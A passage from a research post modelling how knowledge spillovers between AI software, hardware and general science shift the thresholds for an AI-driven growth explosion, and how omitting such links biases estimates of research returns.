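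A link in the opposite direction has a larger effect on one of the thresholds. In this version, software ideas make general research more productive, again with φ = 0.3, in addition to the research tasks that AI already does. General research has a β of 3.1, so s is only about 0.1. If AI does tasks only in software research, a 1% rise in AI labour improves software by fS%, which raises general productivity by about 0.1·fS%. Dividing by labour's share of income, 0.6, gives a rise in output of 0.16·fS%, and chip purchases rise by the same percentage. Better software and more chips together raise AI labour by 1.16·fS%, so AI has to do 1/1.16, or 86%, of software research instead of all of it.

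An economy just past the 86% mark would not explode soon, because the additional 0.16 comes from higher productivity in the whole economy, which takes decades to respond fully, and from chips that still have to be made.

Hardware differs because its β is only 0.2. The same φ of 0.3 from general research to hardware gives an s of 1.5, so 1% more general knowledge eventually makes chips 1.5% better. The coefficient on fA then rises by 0.32 × 1.5, from 0.53 to 1.01. That is just enough for automating general research alone to cause an explosion, which it could never do in the original calibration.

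| Knowledge links restored, each with φ = 0.3 | AI does equal shares everywhere | AI does only software research | AI does only general research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 100% | impossible |
| General research to software | 13.1% | 100% | impossible |
| Software to general research | 13.0% | 86% | impossible |
| Both of these | 12.7% | 84% | impossible |
| General research to hardware | 12.5% | 100% | 99% |
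| The same, with hardware returns corrected | 12.9% | 100% | impossible |

The last row corrects a mistake in the row above it, where the hardware returns of 5 credit chip researchers with all of the 35% yearly growth in transistor density. Their research input grew by about 7% a year. If general knowledge was also helping them, with φ = 0.3 and growth of 1.3% a year, it had the same effect as another 0.39 points of growth in research input. Ideas about chips must then have been getting harder to find slightly faster than the data suggested, and the corrected β is (7 + 0.39)/35 = 0.211 instead of 0.2. This lowers the returns to 4.7, s to 1.42 and the coefficient on fA to 0.99, so automating general research alone is once again not enough.

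A 5% error in one measured return is enough to switch this result between "possible" and "impossible". The equal-shares threshold stays close to 13% in every row because hardware accounts for most of the sum, and none of these links changes hardware's own coefficient much.

### Why estimates made without the link are too high

The hardware correction is an example of a general bias. If other fields contributed to a technology, dividing its growth rate by that of its own research input gives

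measured r = true r + s × (growth of the other field / growth of research input)

The bias was small for hardware because economy-wide productivity grew much more slowly than chip research. The bias can be large when the outside field grows quickly, as science does in the two-sphere example once AI speeds it up.

Suppose the true returns to AI research are 0.8 and its inputs grow at 25% a year, which produces the 20% growth assumed above. With both links set to 0.5, AI grows at 27.5% a year. An economist who divides 27.5 by 25 gets returns of 1.10 and concludes that AI software could explode with everything else held fixed. This conclusion is wrong because the true returns, 0.8, are below 1.

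If AI takes over all AI research on a fixed stock of chips while the links to and from science stay on, the strength of the whole loop equals AI's own returns plus the product of the two links (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

| | AI research alone | With the loop through science |
|---|---|---|
| True returns | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Returns measured without the links | 1.10 | 1.35 |

The economist's 1.10 is wrong for AI research alone but happens to be nearly right for the combined loop, because the errors from leaving science out of both the estimate and the model partly cancel. The economist can therefore be right about whether growth explodes but wrong about why and how fast, since a loop that runs through science is delayed by the time science takes. Correcting only the model makes the result worse, because adding the science loop to the uncorrected estimate counts science's past contribution twice and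 gives 1.35.

Economists know about this problem but have no reliable way to fix it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put missing inputs first in their list of measurement problems, with spillovers from neighbouring fields as an example. They quote Bloom and colleagues, who gave up on studying the falling price of light because they couldn't build a data series for all the research behind it, which included work on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Technologies that draw on many fields are therefore more likely to be missing from the published estimates, so those estimates are a poor guide to how large spillovers are in general.

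The error can also go the other way. The number of specialists in a new field starts near zero, so it grows much faster than the number of people doing related work. Erdil and colleagues point out that counting only the specialists can then greatly overstate how fast research input grew, which makes the measured returns too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes the same point about AI. Counting only people who publish in one branch of AI misses those in adjacent fields, which biases the estimate unless both groups grew at the same rate.

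Adding outside research to the regression as another variable may not solve this problem. Economists have tried this with countries in place of research fields, using foreign research to help explain domestic productivity. *International R&D Spillovers and other Unobserved Common Spillovers and Shocks* (2015) finds that the resulting estimates are seriously biased if the countries share influences that the economist doesn't observe, and that the estimated returns to a country's own research are affected too. AI and the sciences share at least one such influence, cheap computers, which sped up both in the same years, so an economist could easily mistake AI progress that came from better chips for an effect of science.

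Even perfect data on growth rates would not be enough to calculate s, because s is φ divided by β and growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. In the American data behind the economy-wide estimate, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15%. The ratio of the two gives returns of 0.27, fairly close to the usual 0.32. But λ and β are hard to estimate separately, because the two series rise together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data contain only about as much information for this purpose as three independent years. Erdil and colleagues get a best fit of 5.4 for β, with a standard error of 2.5. With β at 5.4 instead of 3.1, the link from software to general research lowers the software-only threshold to 92% instead of 86%.

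They also find that the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research input, as measured, has no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, and it's more likely that research input is poorly measured. Still, the economy-wide β of 3.1, on which so many of these results depend, relies on an assumed λ rather than a measured one.

### Which results depend on the links

Several of the best-known estimates for AI software are close to a threshold, where results change most easily. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency would fall to 1 if outside research supplied 6.5% of the measured progress. The estimate of 3.45 for taking over research tasks would stay above 1 with an outside contribution of up to 71%. Both have to exceed 1, so science that makes AI cheaper to run could decide the outcome, while science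 that only helps AI do new kinds of tasks would raise the estimate that is already well above 1.

Uncertainty about software progress is a bigger problem than the missing links, though. In the same paper's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is even more sensitive to this rate. They set the returns to AI research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Their 15% threshold for the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on that value; the current gain is about 9%. If outside science supplied a tenth of the efficiency gains, the threshold would rise to 17%, and the conclusion would be the same. But one estimate they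 cite, which counts every stage of development, has efficiency improving tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%.

Growth in research input is also becoming hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing one growth rate by another works only when both are fairly steady, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to keep working if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

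Some conclusions hardly depend on whether AI and science are linked. These include a forecast of AI progress over the next three years, as long as AI's own inputs keep growing quickly, and the 13% threshold for automation across all sectors. Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically also holds either way, because neither link between software and general research changes the coefficient on production.

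Forecasts of science depend heavily on the link from AI. In the two-sphere example, science grows at 11.3% in the long run with the link and 1.3% without it. Even at a fifth of that strength, with s at 0.1, science would grow at 3.3%. Any estimate of future medical progress or income that leaves out this link rests on a strong assumption, even if its forecast of AI is exactly right.

The value of funding science is the most fragile result, because the quantities involved are so small. On Clancy's figures, a year's pause in basic science lowers productivity by 0.25%, less than the 1.3% in the example above. With s at 0.5 and AI's own inputs sustaining 20% growth, the link raises AI's growth rate only to 20.7%, but the pause still delays AI by about two days. In his preferred model, a delay of four to nine days cancels the whole benefit of a year of science, so two days cancel between a quarter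 and a half of it. If AI's own inputs sustain only 2% growth, the delay is 17 days and outweighs the benefit. For someone who thinks earlier AI would be good, the same delays count in favour of science and could more than double its value.
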